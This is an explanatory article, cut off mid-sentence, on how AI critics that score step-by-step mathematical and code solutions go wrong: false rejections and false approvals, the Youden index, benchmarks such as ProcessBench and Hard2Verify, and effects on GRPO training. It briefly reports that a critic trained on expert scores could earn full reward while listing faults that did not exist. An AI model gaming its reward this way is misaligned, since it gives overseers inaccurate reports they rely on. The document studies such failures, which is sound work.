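# Errors of AI critics that score step-by-step work: false rejections, false approvals and their effect on revision and training

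## How a generator and a critic work together, and the two ways a verdict can be wrong

Language models often make mistakes when they solve mathematical problems, write programs or draft proofs step by step. A common remedy is to pair a generator, the model that writes the solution, with a critic, a model that judges it. The judgement may be a score, a verdict of right or wrong, or written comments. Some critics judge the whole solution, while others judge each step, meaning one unit of reasoning, such as a paragraph. A critic can mistakenly reject sound work or approve flawed work. Developers use its judgements both while a system works on a problem and while they train it, so these mistakes can affect much more than the solution being judged.

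A problem from ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions in which human experts marked the first error, gives room for both mistakes. The task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, print an attempt by a small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Shortened, it runs:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos(θ + 360k) = cos θ for any whole number k.
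2. Subtracting 360° from 568° leaves 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is even, meaning that cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to n = 28, but the right answer is 152. Step 3 drops a minus sign. The correct formula is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have turned 208° into 152°.

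A critic might reject step 2 on the grounds that 208 lies outside the permitted range. That objection would be wrong, because step 2 only simplifies the angle and proposes no value for n. If the critic also approved step 3, a generator that acted on both verdicts would rework correct arithmetic and leave the missing minus sign in step 3 uncorrected. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from 2024, did better than this hypothetical critic. It put θ = 30° into the formula in step 3, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly named that step as the first error.

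### What happens to a verdict

The most direct use of a critic's verdict is to request a revision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes this pattern as generate, critique, revise, repeated until the output meets a quality threshold or the number of rounds reaches a limit. The feedback may come from the same model under a different prompt, from a separate model, or from a tool such as a test suite. Rethlas, a theorem-proving system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), clearly separates the generator from the critic. The generator keeps its notes and a record of dead ends from round to round, while the critic starts afresh each time and receives only the written proof and its references. The critic returns a list of errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair, and the loop ends when both lists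 are empty.

When a critic judges single steps, the system can intervene before the solution is finished. In the system described in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a failed check stops the generator mid-solution. A controller deletes everything after the faulty step, adds a short note saying that the step is wrong and why, and lets the generator continue from there. The generator has to work out the correction itself.

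The critic's verdicts can also help choose among solutions. The generator writes many, and the critic's scores rank or filter them. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points to the same pattern in programming, where unit tests filter the candidates, in formal theorem proving, where a proof checker does, and in mathematics, where learned critics do. The remaining use is in training, where the verdict becomes a reward, a number that the training procedure tries to increase by changing the generator.

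DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined all of these. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first used a critic's scores as the generator's training reward. For the hardest competition problems, they then used a single model to both write and judge proofs. They started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, kept the highest-scoring proofs, and had the model rewrite them using selected critiques. They repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

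How much harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the critic is used. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) observes that when a loop keeps generating until one candidate passes, rejecting a correct answer only reduces throughput, whereas approving a wrong one delivers it to the user. False approvals matter even more in Danus, a successor to Rethlas in which several agents build on a shared store of approved claims. Liu warns that false lemmas accumulate there and can ruin a run. False rejections matter more when correct solutions are rare. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) set a strict limit on false rejections because throwing out a valid solution to an open problem may mean losing the discovery.

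### Four kinds of critic

An outcome check evaluates only the end product, either by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running a finished program against tests. On the cosine problem, it would reject 28 without pointing to step 3, and it would approve a solution that reached 152 through two errors that cancelled out.

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. In the standard design, which *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adopts, developers attach a small classifier to a language model. The model reads the question and the steps in one pass, and after each step the classifier outputs the probability that the solution so far contains an error. It gives no reasons. Turning these scores into verdicts requires choosing a threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce false rejections increases false approvals, and vice versa.

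A prompted language model is a general-purpose model instructed to act as a critic. Zheng and colleagues had such models check a solution paragraph by paragraph and identify the first paragraph with an error. Because the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, it can test a formula by substituting a number, as QwQ-32B-Preview did.

A trained written critic also produces prose, but its developers have trained it to critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that attaches comments to quoted passages of code. Its training rewarded critiques that human contractors would rate highly. The DeepSeekMath-V2 critic summarises the problems in a proof and then assigns 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues noticed that a critic trained only to match expert scores could earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly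 while listing faults that did not exist, so they trained another model to check the critic's comments. Nie and colleagues divide the work similarly in their system, OSVerify, where one agent proposes errors as widely as it can and another decides whether each is real and serious.

### Two error rates and the Youden index

The false rejection rate, written a, is the share of sound work that a critic marks as wrong. The false approval rate, b, is the share of flawed work that it marks as right. Recent, strong models make both mistakes. Liu reports that twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify then found one. Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints and, in each, found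 mistakes that the company's internal models had overlooked, although Liu says the main conclusions survived revision. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with AI agents, describes errors of false rejection by a critic whose spurious objections included mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality.

A single number combines the two rates:

J = 1 − a − b

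This is the Youden index, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) use in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, to describe how informative a critic's verdicts are. J is the share of sound work the critic approves, 1 − a, minus the share of flawed work it approves, b. A perfect critic has J = 1. A critic that approves everything has J = 0, as does one that decides by coin toss. If J is negative, the critic approves flawed work more often than sound work, so its verdicts mislead anyone who relies on them.

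A hypothetical critic of whole solutions wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones and approves 30% of wrong ones, so J = 1 − 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.50. A hypothetical critic of single steps wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps and approves 30% of flawed ones, so J = 0.65. Despite its higher J, the step critic may be worse at judging a whole solution, because a long solution has many sound steps that it could wrongly reject.

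Nor does J reveal how much approved work is sound. That depends on what the generator supplies. Suppose the whole-solution critic reads 1,000 solutions, half of them correct. It approves 400 correct ones and 150 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the approved pile is wrong. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, as might happen on hard problems. The critic now approves 80 correct solutions and 270 wrong ones, and more than three quarters of the pile is wrong, with the same critic and the same J. Nie and colleagues express this as the number of approved solutions an expert has to read for each correct one among them. With p for the share of solutions that are correct, it is

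1 + (1 − p)b / (p(1 − a))

which comes to 1.4 in the easy case and 4.4 in the hard one.

The usual names for these errors can be confusing because their meanings differ between fields. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that earned a reward. Gupta and Joshi define it that way. In bug detection, it is a warning about a bug that isn't there. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, counted 328 such warnings among 433 alarms from a code scanner at the Chinese company Tencent. *Theorist Toolbox* uses the bug-detection meaning and calls a missed flaw a "false negative." A "high false-positive rate" can therefore describe a critic that is far too lenient or one that is far too harsh, depending on who is writing. The terms "false rejection" and "false approval" avoid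 this confusion because they name the mistake itself.

### What counts as a correct step

Measuring either rate requires telling sound steps from flawed ones, which can be difficult for single steps. Step 4 of the cosine solution is true, since cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, but it doesn't bring the solution closer to 152. The last line, n = 28, is false but follows from the lines before it. Whether a critic is wrong to reject either line depends on whether "correct" means valid in itself, useful for reaching the answer, or valid given an earlier mistake.

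Studies differ in how they label steps that depend on an earlier mistake. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls a step an "accumulation error" if it is valid in isolation but rests on a wrong premise. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorts the steps a critic flags into new errors, errors carried over from earlier steps, restatements of an earlier wrong result, and steps with nothing wrong. It counts objections to all but the last group as fair. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, labels a step as correct if it only restates an earlier mistake, and as incorrect if it uses the mistake to advance the argument, for instance to eliminate an answer choice. A critic that flags a bare restatement is therefore right under the second paper's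 rules but makes a false rejection under the third's. Comparing error rates from two studies tells us little unless we also compare their labelling rules.

A verdict may also depend on whether a step is useful. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) requires a step to be free of fallacy and to make progress towards the solution. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) separates routine computation from needless backtracking and from invalid reasoning, even in solutions that end in the right answer. A step that abandons a good line of argument need not contain a false statement. Rollout labels, which grade a step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer, measure something closer to usefulness than to validity. *GPRM* (2026) notes that some steps can be recognised as useful only in hindsight, so it gives its critic the whole solution, whereas a conventional PRM is given only the steps so far. Errors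 also differ in severity. Nie and colleagues class real errors as minor or substantial, and point out that an error harmless in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in production.

Many studies avoid most of this difficulty by judging only the first error. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The algebra that follows may obey every rule and still be on a wrong path, and experts could argue indefinitely about whether it is correct. Zheng and colleagues' annotators therefore marked the earliest error and stopped. Jia and colleagues also locate the first error, but they do it by labelling prefixes, each of which contains every step up to a given one. A prefix is sound until it includes the first error, after which all longer prefixes are flawed.

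The rule is sensible, but it ignores whatever a critic does after the first error, including false alarms that would confuse a revision. It is also hard to apply to solutions that try an approach, drop it and recover, which reasoning models often write, because it is unclear whether the abandoned attempt counts as the first error. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* resolves this by instructing its critic to ignore attempts that the solution later abandons or corrects.

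### From verdict to training signal

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to train on verdicts. Shao and colleagues trained both their critic and their generator with it. For each problem the generator, which the training literature calls the policy, writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward r, here 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage:

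A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with larger changes for advantages further from zero.

Suppose the generator writes four answers to the cosine problem, and only the first is right. The table gives each answer's reward, followed by its advantage, under a perfect critic and under two critics that each make one mistake.

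| Answer | Faultless critic | Critic approves B | Critic rejects A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: n = 152 | 1, +1.73 | 1, +1.00 | 0, 0 |
| B: n = 28 | 0, −0.58 | 1, +1.00 | 0, 0 |
| C: n = 28 | 0, −0.58 | 0, −1.00 | 0, 0 |
| D: n = 62 | 0, −0.58 | 0, −1.00 | 0, 0 |

With a faultless critic, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training pushes the generator strongly towards A, the only right answer. If the critic falsely approves B, training favours B exactly as much as A, and the push towards A shrinks by over 40%. Training also pushes the generator away from C, even though C gives the same wrong answer as B. If the critic instead falsely rejects A, all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing from a problem it had solved. If two of the four answers had been right and the critic had rejected one of them, the rejected answer would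 have received an advantage of −0.58, and training would have pushed the generator away from correct reasoning.

When each answer gets one reward, the advantage also applies to the whole answer. If B is the cosine solution from ProcessBench, a false approval reinforces the correct subtraction in step 2 and the incorrect identity in step 3 by the same amount.

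## Measuring how often a critic is wrong

To measure a critic's error rates, researchers need solutions whose mistakes they already know. The usual test is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to math problems. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from three harder sets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Of the solutions, 2,221 contain an error and 1,179 do not.

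For each solution, the critic must name the earliest flawed step or answer that there is none. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics to supply the correct answers. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it, until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total.

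They score a critic separately on flawed and correct solutions. Let e be the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names exactly the right step. Let c be the share of correct solutions that it clears, meaning that it finds no error in them. The headline score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ec / (e + c)

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of the two numbers it combines, and a critic can't get a high score by approving or rejecting everything. But a critic that approves too much and one that rejects too much can get similarly low F1 scores, as these results on OlympiadBench show.

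| Critic | First error located (e) | Correct solutions cleared (c) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.4% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 2.1% | 99.1% | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 54.6% | 57.8 |
| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% | 87.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected nearly every correct solution, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct rejected hardly any solutions at all. A generator that revised its work whenever the Llama model rejected it would rework nearly all of its correct solutions. Among the higher-scoring critics, QwQ-32B-Preview has a better F1 than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but it rejected 45% of correct solutions, compared with 6%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is therefore the better choice when keeping correct solutions is essential, despite its lower F1.

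A critic's measured error rate also depends on how its verdict is produced. For the open models in the table, Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight responses. With only a single response, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted just 13.3% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions.

All of these models date from 2024, when the best PRM had an average F1 of 56.5 across the four sets. In November 2026, *GPRM* reports 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model, still well below the 87.9 that o1-mini had reached two years earlier. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, needed a reliable critic for another experiment and tested a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 ProcessBench solutions. It located the first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 correct ones, for an F1 of about 91.

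That result somewhat overstates the model's ability, because Theron used only GSM8K and MATH problems and supplied the reference solutions. On the same two sets, o1-mini had averaged 86% and 96.5%. The score has barely changed in two years, so the easier half of ProcessBench can probably measure little further improvement.

### Missed errors and misplaced objections

ProcessBench directly gives a critic's false rejection rate for whole solutions. A critic that clears 95.6% of correct solutions falsely rejects the other 4.4%. The false approval rate is harder to obtain, because a critic can fail on a flawed solution either by finding no error, which is a false approval, or by objecting to the wrong step. The failure rate on flawed solutions, 1 − e, is therefore only an upper limit on the false approval rate. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, failed on 67.6% of flawed OlympiadBench solutions,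 but it also objected to 98.5% of correct ones, so most of its failures must have been objections to the wrong step.

A simple way to separate objections at the wrong step from wrong judgements of the whole solution is to score the same verdicts under looser rules. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses three rules for flawed solutions. The strictest accepts only the exact step, the second also accepts a step next to it, and the third accepts any objection. On ProcessBench, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rose from 84.7% under the strictest rule to 90.4% under the second and 96.2% under the third, so three quarters of its failures under the strictest rule were misplaced objections. Similarly, 9 of Claude Opus 5.5's 15 failures on flawed solutions in Theron's test were off by a single step. *OPV* also reports an F1, but it is computed from precision and recall on correct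 solutions, so it isn't comparable with the ProcessBench F1.

*GPRM* reports that a critic given only the steps so far located the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. When the critic was also given the later steps, it flagged the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, largely because it stopped penalising detours that proved useful later.

Whether misplacement matters depends on how the critic is used. A filter that keeps or discards whole solutions still correctly discards a flawed one if the critic rejects it for the wrong reason. But a controller that deletes everything from the flagged step onwards will throw away sound work if the objection comes too early, and keep the flaw if it comes too late.

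Scores for locating the first error also need a baseline, because first errors cluster at certain positions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing from position alone is 19% to 23% accurate on three of the ProcessBench sets. Qwen2.5-7B reached 52% on GSM8K but only 33% on Omni-MATH, so guessing could have achieved much of its score on the harder problems. First errors can be far more concentrated in records of AI agents. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers agents doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occur at the agent's first tool call, so a program that always chose that call would score 68.1% without reading the records.

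### Flawed steps behind right answers

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among the solutions with right answers, annotators found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A right answer was therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning on the hardest problems.

Those solutions came from 2024 models, but the problem persists. Wu and colleagues ran their critic, OPV, over 674,000 mathematical solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The makers of that collection had checked only the final answers. OPV flagged 53,700 solutions, and human experts who reviewed 50 of them upheld 44 of the objections. That implies about 7% of the collection has flawed reasoning, and the true figure is probably higher, because OPV must have missed some errors. In Theron's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5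 found an error in 120 (16%) of 733 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had reached the right answer. Theron had picked problems that Llama solved only some of the time, which may have raised the share.

These figures matter because checking the final answer is the easiest way to decide whether a critic was right. A perfect critic would object to 51.8% of the right-answer solutions from Omni-MATH. A researcher who counts every solution with a right answer as sound would record all of those objections as false rejections. The same shortcut causes problems when developers use final answers to label steps for training.

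### Tests that label every step

ProcessBench marks only the first error in a solution and does not sort errors by kind. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench*, a test with 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labelled steps, which also marks later errors and sorts errors by kind. They took correct solutions from PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels that OpenAI published in 2023, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to introduce errors of a chosen kind.

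PRMBench has nine categories. Two cover needless reasoning, either redundant or circular steps. Four cover false or inconsistent statements, such as a step that contradicts an earlier one or applies a rule outside its domain. Two more cover missing conditions and subtly altered statements. The last presents several correct solutions to the same problem, to test whether the critic rejects an unfamiliar approach.

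This design reveals weaknesses that a single score would hide. The 14 PRMs that Song and colleagues tested averaged 60.0 on false or inconsistent statements but 51.7 on needless reasoning, which may be because a redundant step can still be true. The best of the 25 models in the original study scored 68.8 overall, compared with 83.8 for human volunteers. *GPRM* raised the best model score to 74.6 in 2026.

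However, GPT-4o's deliberate errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make by accident. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Hard2Verify* and use natural mistakes instead. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which call for a proof or another open-ended answer. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake or relied on a result that the solution had not properly justified. By this strict standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

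Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound steps approved and the share of flawed steps rejected. If a is the false rejection rate and b is the false approval rate, balanced accuracy is (1 − a + 1 − b) / 2, so J, which is 1 − a − b, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

| Critic | Balanced accuracy on steps | J |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 0.73 |
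| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 0.12 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 38.5% | −0.23 |

Skywork-PRM-7B did worse than chance. Most of the weak critics failed by approving nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the share of sound steps accepted and the share of flawed steps rejected, so both shares can be calculated. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct they are about 98% and 10%, meaning that it rejected only about 2% of sound steps but approved about 90% of flawed ones. For GPT-5 they are 94% and 79%. If GPT-5 also erred towards approval, it rejected about 6% of sound steps and approved about 21% of flawed ones, which is not far from the hypothetical step critic's 5% and 30%. GPT-5 was less accurate at locating the first error in a solution, with a balanced accuracy of 70.6%.

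Other tests extend step-level labels beyond mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science, where about 65% of the errors are logical and 9% computational. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools, and reports both the share of all steps on which a critic matches the human label and the share of runs in which the critic finds the same first error as the human labels. Long runs count for more in the step score because they contain more steps.

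*CatchBench* (2026) tests the harder task of naming the decisive mistake in a failed agent run. GPT-5.5 did this in 45% of runs, compared with 21% for the best method that used only the run's structure. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45% to 50% in repeated trials. On the public evidence, current frontier models are much better at finding errors in school mathematics than in agents' work.

For code, *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) comes close to a step-level test. It defines eleven kinds of defect in how a coding agent works, including poor tool use and poor context management. But it grades the coding agent rather than a critic, so it gives no false rejection or false approval rate.

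### What small error rates add up to

A false rejection rate of 5% per step sounds low, but it adds up over a long solution. If the critic's errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false objection in n sound steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

The hypothetical step critic falsely rejects at least one step in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of correct ten-step solutions, while the hypothetical critic of whole solutions falsely rejects only 20%. The step critic already rejects more than 20% of correct solutions at five steps, and it rejects nearly half at 13 steps, about the average length in PRMBench. Its false rejection rate per step would have to fall to 2.2% for it to reject only 20% of correct ten-step solutions.

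Independence between steps is a strong assumption. A critic that wrongly objects to a certain notation may do so in every step of one solution and never in another. Its false objections would then be concentrated in fewer solutions, and fewer than 40% of correct solutions would receive one.

Suppose a ten-step solution has one flaw, in step 5. To identify step 5 as the first error, the critic must approve the four sound steps before it and then reject step 5, which happens 0.95⁴ × 0.70 = 57% of the time. It approves all ten steps 19% of the time, and in the remaining 24% its first objection is to a sound step. On a test made up of such solutions and correct ones, its F1 would be 58. Treating its 43% failure rate on flawed solutions as its false approval rate would more than double the true figure of 19%. As a judge of whole solutions, this critic has J = 1 − 0.40 − 0.19 = 0.41, which is lower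 than the whole-solution critic's 0.50, even though this critic's J for single steps is 0.65.

The share of a critic's rejections that are correct depends on how many steps are flawed. Suppose 5% of steps are flawed, and the critic rejects 70% of flawed steps and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it will reject, on average, 35 of the 50 flawed steps and 47.5 of the 950 sound ones, so only 42% of its rejections will be correct. A generator that revises every step this critic rejects will mostly be revising sound work.

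With the mix of steps in Hard2Verify, the same critic would reject 546 of the 780 flawed steps and 54 of the 1,080 sound ones, so 91% of its objections would be right. The precision of a critic's objections on a test full of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to their precision on the work of a generator that makes few.

### What the summary measures hide

J doesn't account for the mix of sound and flawed steps, and it gives the two errors equal weight. A critic that rejects 30% of sound steps and approves 5% of flawed ones has a J of 0.65, the same as the standing step critic, but it would raise at least one false objection in 97% of correct ten-step solutions. J also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or concentrated in one kind of work, which matters a great deal in training.

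J is useful for correcting a count. If a critic rejects a share q of all steps, the true share of flawed steps is

(q − a) / J

The step critic in the example rejected 8.25% of steps, and (0.0825 − 0.05) / 0.65 recovers the true rate of 5%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of labels in image collections, uses the same formula and shows that it becomes unreliable when the divisor, J, is small. On one set of images, J was only 0.06, so an error of one percentage point in q would shift the answer by about 17 points.

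For critics that output a score, researchers often report a threshold curve, which plots the share of flawed steps caught against the share of sound steps rejected at every threshold. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect critic and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The area measures how well the scores rank steps, but a threshold that works well on one set of problems can work badly on another.

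Zheng and colleagues used GSM8K to set the score threshold for Skywork-PRM-7B. With that threshold, the model accepted 31.9% of correct solutions on OlympiadBench. With a threshold tuned to OlympiadBench, it accepted 48.1%, and the share of errors it located barely changed. Papers choose thresholds differently, which makes published scores harder to compare. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) searches for the single threshold with the highest F1 on validation data, while Pandit and colleagues fix theirs in advance.

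The area can also overstate how well a critic detects errors. Later steps are more likely to come after an error, so a score that simply fell with every step would do better than chance. Theron had four small models state their confidence after each step of their own work, and compared only steps at the same position. The areas were between 0.50 and 0.56, so the models' stated confidence gave almost no indication of whether a step was sound. Even without this problem, the area averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a system can reach with an imperfect critic depends on the strict end of the curve, where false approvals are close to zero.

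Agreement with human labels is the easiest measure to understand and perhaps the most misleading. When 5% of steps are flawed, a critic that approves everything agrees with a perfect annotator 95% of the time. A critic that catches 70% of the flaws but wrongly rejects about 5% of the correct steps agrees only 94% of the time.

A critic with a higher score for locating errors is not necessarily more useful. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) had ten PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to each problem. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B has an average ProcessBench F1 of 31.5 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K has 56.5, but both led to an average accuracy of 60.4%. All ten fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, although a perfect choice would have reached 69.1%. Picking one of eight solutions requires only a rough ranking, so a critic may do it fairly well without locating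 the errors.

### Errors in the human labels

All of these measures depend on the human labels being right. In ProcessBench, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions that remained in the test, but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The labels are least certain where critics score worst, so some of the apparent critic errors there may be annotator errors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels probably remain, especially on olympiad problems. ProcessBench discarded 30% of its solutions, which made the labels more reliable but probably also removed many of the hardest cases and so made critics look better. *LSR-Ben* discarded about 15%.

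PRM800K may be worse. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of its labels are wrong. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) infer an error rate of up to 25% from the requirement that annotators agree with expert labels more than 75% of the time, but they did not count actual mistakes. Both figures are concerning because many PRMs were trained on PRM800K and PRMBench takes its solutions from it. Song and colleagues had volunteers check 10% of PRMBench, and they judged just over 92% of GPT-4o's changes to be correct.

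A few label errors can badly distort a measured false approval rate when flawed steps are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are flawed, and annotators wrongly mark 2% of the sound steps as flawed and 10% of the flawed steps as sound. They label 64 steps as flawed, but only 45 of those really are. A perfect critic rejects those 45 and approves the other 19, so its measured false approval rate is 19 out of 64, or about 30%. A researcher with only these labels could not tell whether a measured 30% came from the critic's errors or the annotators'.

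One way to account for annotators' mistakes is to measure how often they make them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* did this by including images with known true labels in its audit. The annotator never marked a correct label as wrong but missed 29% of the wrong labels, and the paper corrected its estimates for these error rates.

Another approach is to replace human judgement with rules where possible. Pisano and Navigli generated nearly a million reasoning steps from planning puzzles, such as rearranging blocks, in which a program can check whether each move is possible and whether it leads towards the goal. These labels are precise, but the puzzles are very different from olympiad proofs.

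To save human effort, *AudioProcessBench* uses two strong models from different families to label each step. Their agreement determines what kind of human review the example gets. This method is weakest at catching mistakes that both models make.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that PRM800K's annotators stopped labelling each solution at its first error, even though a later step can repair it. The dataset's labels therefore can't show whether a critic would recognise the repair.

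### Measuring on the generator's current work

A critic's error rate depends on the work it scores. ProcessBench's solutions come from models that did not reason at length before answering, and Wu and colleagues argue that newer models make subtler mistakes. On their harder test, OPV-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy at telling flawed solutions from correct ones was 75.6%, down from 96.2% on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's F1 fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The newer tests have harder problems as well as stronger generators, so these drops can't be attributed to the generators alone.

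Gupta and Joshi cite more direct evidence, in which the share of wrong solutions that one critic approved rose from 32% to 83% as the generator grew stronger. The critic also rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A generator changes throughout training, so error rates measured beforehand can soon be out of date.

Measuring a critic's error rates on current work requires experts to label a fresh sample of steps. If the generator is good, the sample must be large because few steps are flawed. If 5% are flawed, a sample of 1,000 steps will contain about 50 flawed ones. If the critic approves 15 of those, its estimated false approval rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. The estimated false rejection rate is much more precise because it is based on about 950 correct steps. Labelling only the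 steps the critic rejected would take less work, but it would not show how many flawed steps the critic approved.

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their critics in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. In October 2026 they proposed a reporting protocol for studies that train models on automatic verdicts.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Critic | Its identity, version and settings; whether it judges steps or whole solutions; any limit on its output; separately, the grader that scores the final results |
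| Errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or follow some feature of the work; tests with inputs designed to fool the critic; the share of unusable responses |
| Training | A trusted reward beside the critic's; results for the best and the final version of the generator; success within several attempts as well as one; variation between runs |
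| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs that reward answers at random or for format alone; problems newer than the models; results by problem and category |
| Labels and data | An audit of the reference labels; the filtering of any data taken from other models; the verdicts and code |

Under the protocol, researchers who derive rewards from the generator's own answers, for instance by majority vote, should also check those rewards against true answers.

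Few of the results above would meet this standard. Theron's validation of Claude Opus 5.5 reports the model, its inputs and the sample size, but the model cleared 97 of 100 correct solutions, which is compatible with a false rejection rate anywhere from 1% to 8%. A study of a critic that judges single steps should also state how it labels steps that follow an error, what share of steps is flawed, what threshold it uses, and how many failures on flawed solutions are missed errors and how many are objections to the wrong step.

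## Step labels inferred from final answers

Labelling steps by hand takes experts a long time, and developers usually train a PRM on hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions. Final answers are much cheaper to check, so many developers infer the step labels from them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced the usual method. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimate that potential by experiment. A completing model, which need not be the generator that wrote the solution, receives the problem and the solution up to a given step. It writes N completions, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. If K of them are right, there are two ways to label the step:

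soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, otherwise 0

Step 2 of the cosine solution correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208°. Suppose a model completes the solution eight times from there. Three completions reach 152, and five drop the minus sign and end at 28. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1. Suppose the model also writes eight completions from step 3, which contains the false formula. Seven end at 28, but in the other the model tests the formula on a number, finds the wrong sign and reaches 152. The soft label is 1/8, or 0.125, and the hard label is again 1, so the flawed step is labelled correct. If all eight completions from step 2 had reached wrong answers, its correct subtraction would have received a hard label of 0.

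The PRM then learns to predict the labels. For a step with label y and PRM score p, training reduces the cross-entropy loss

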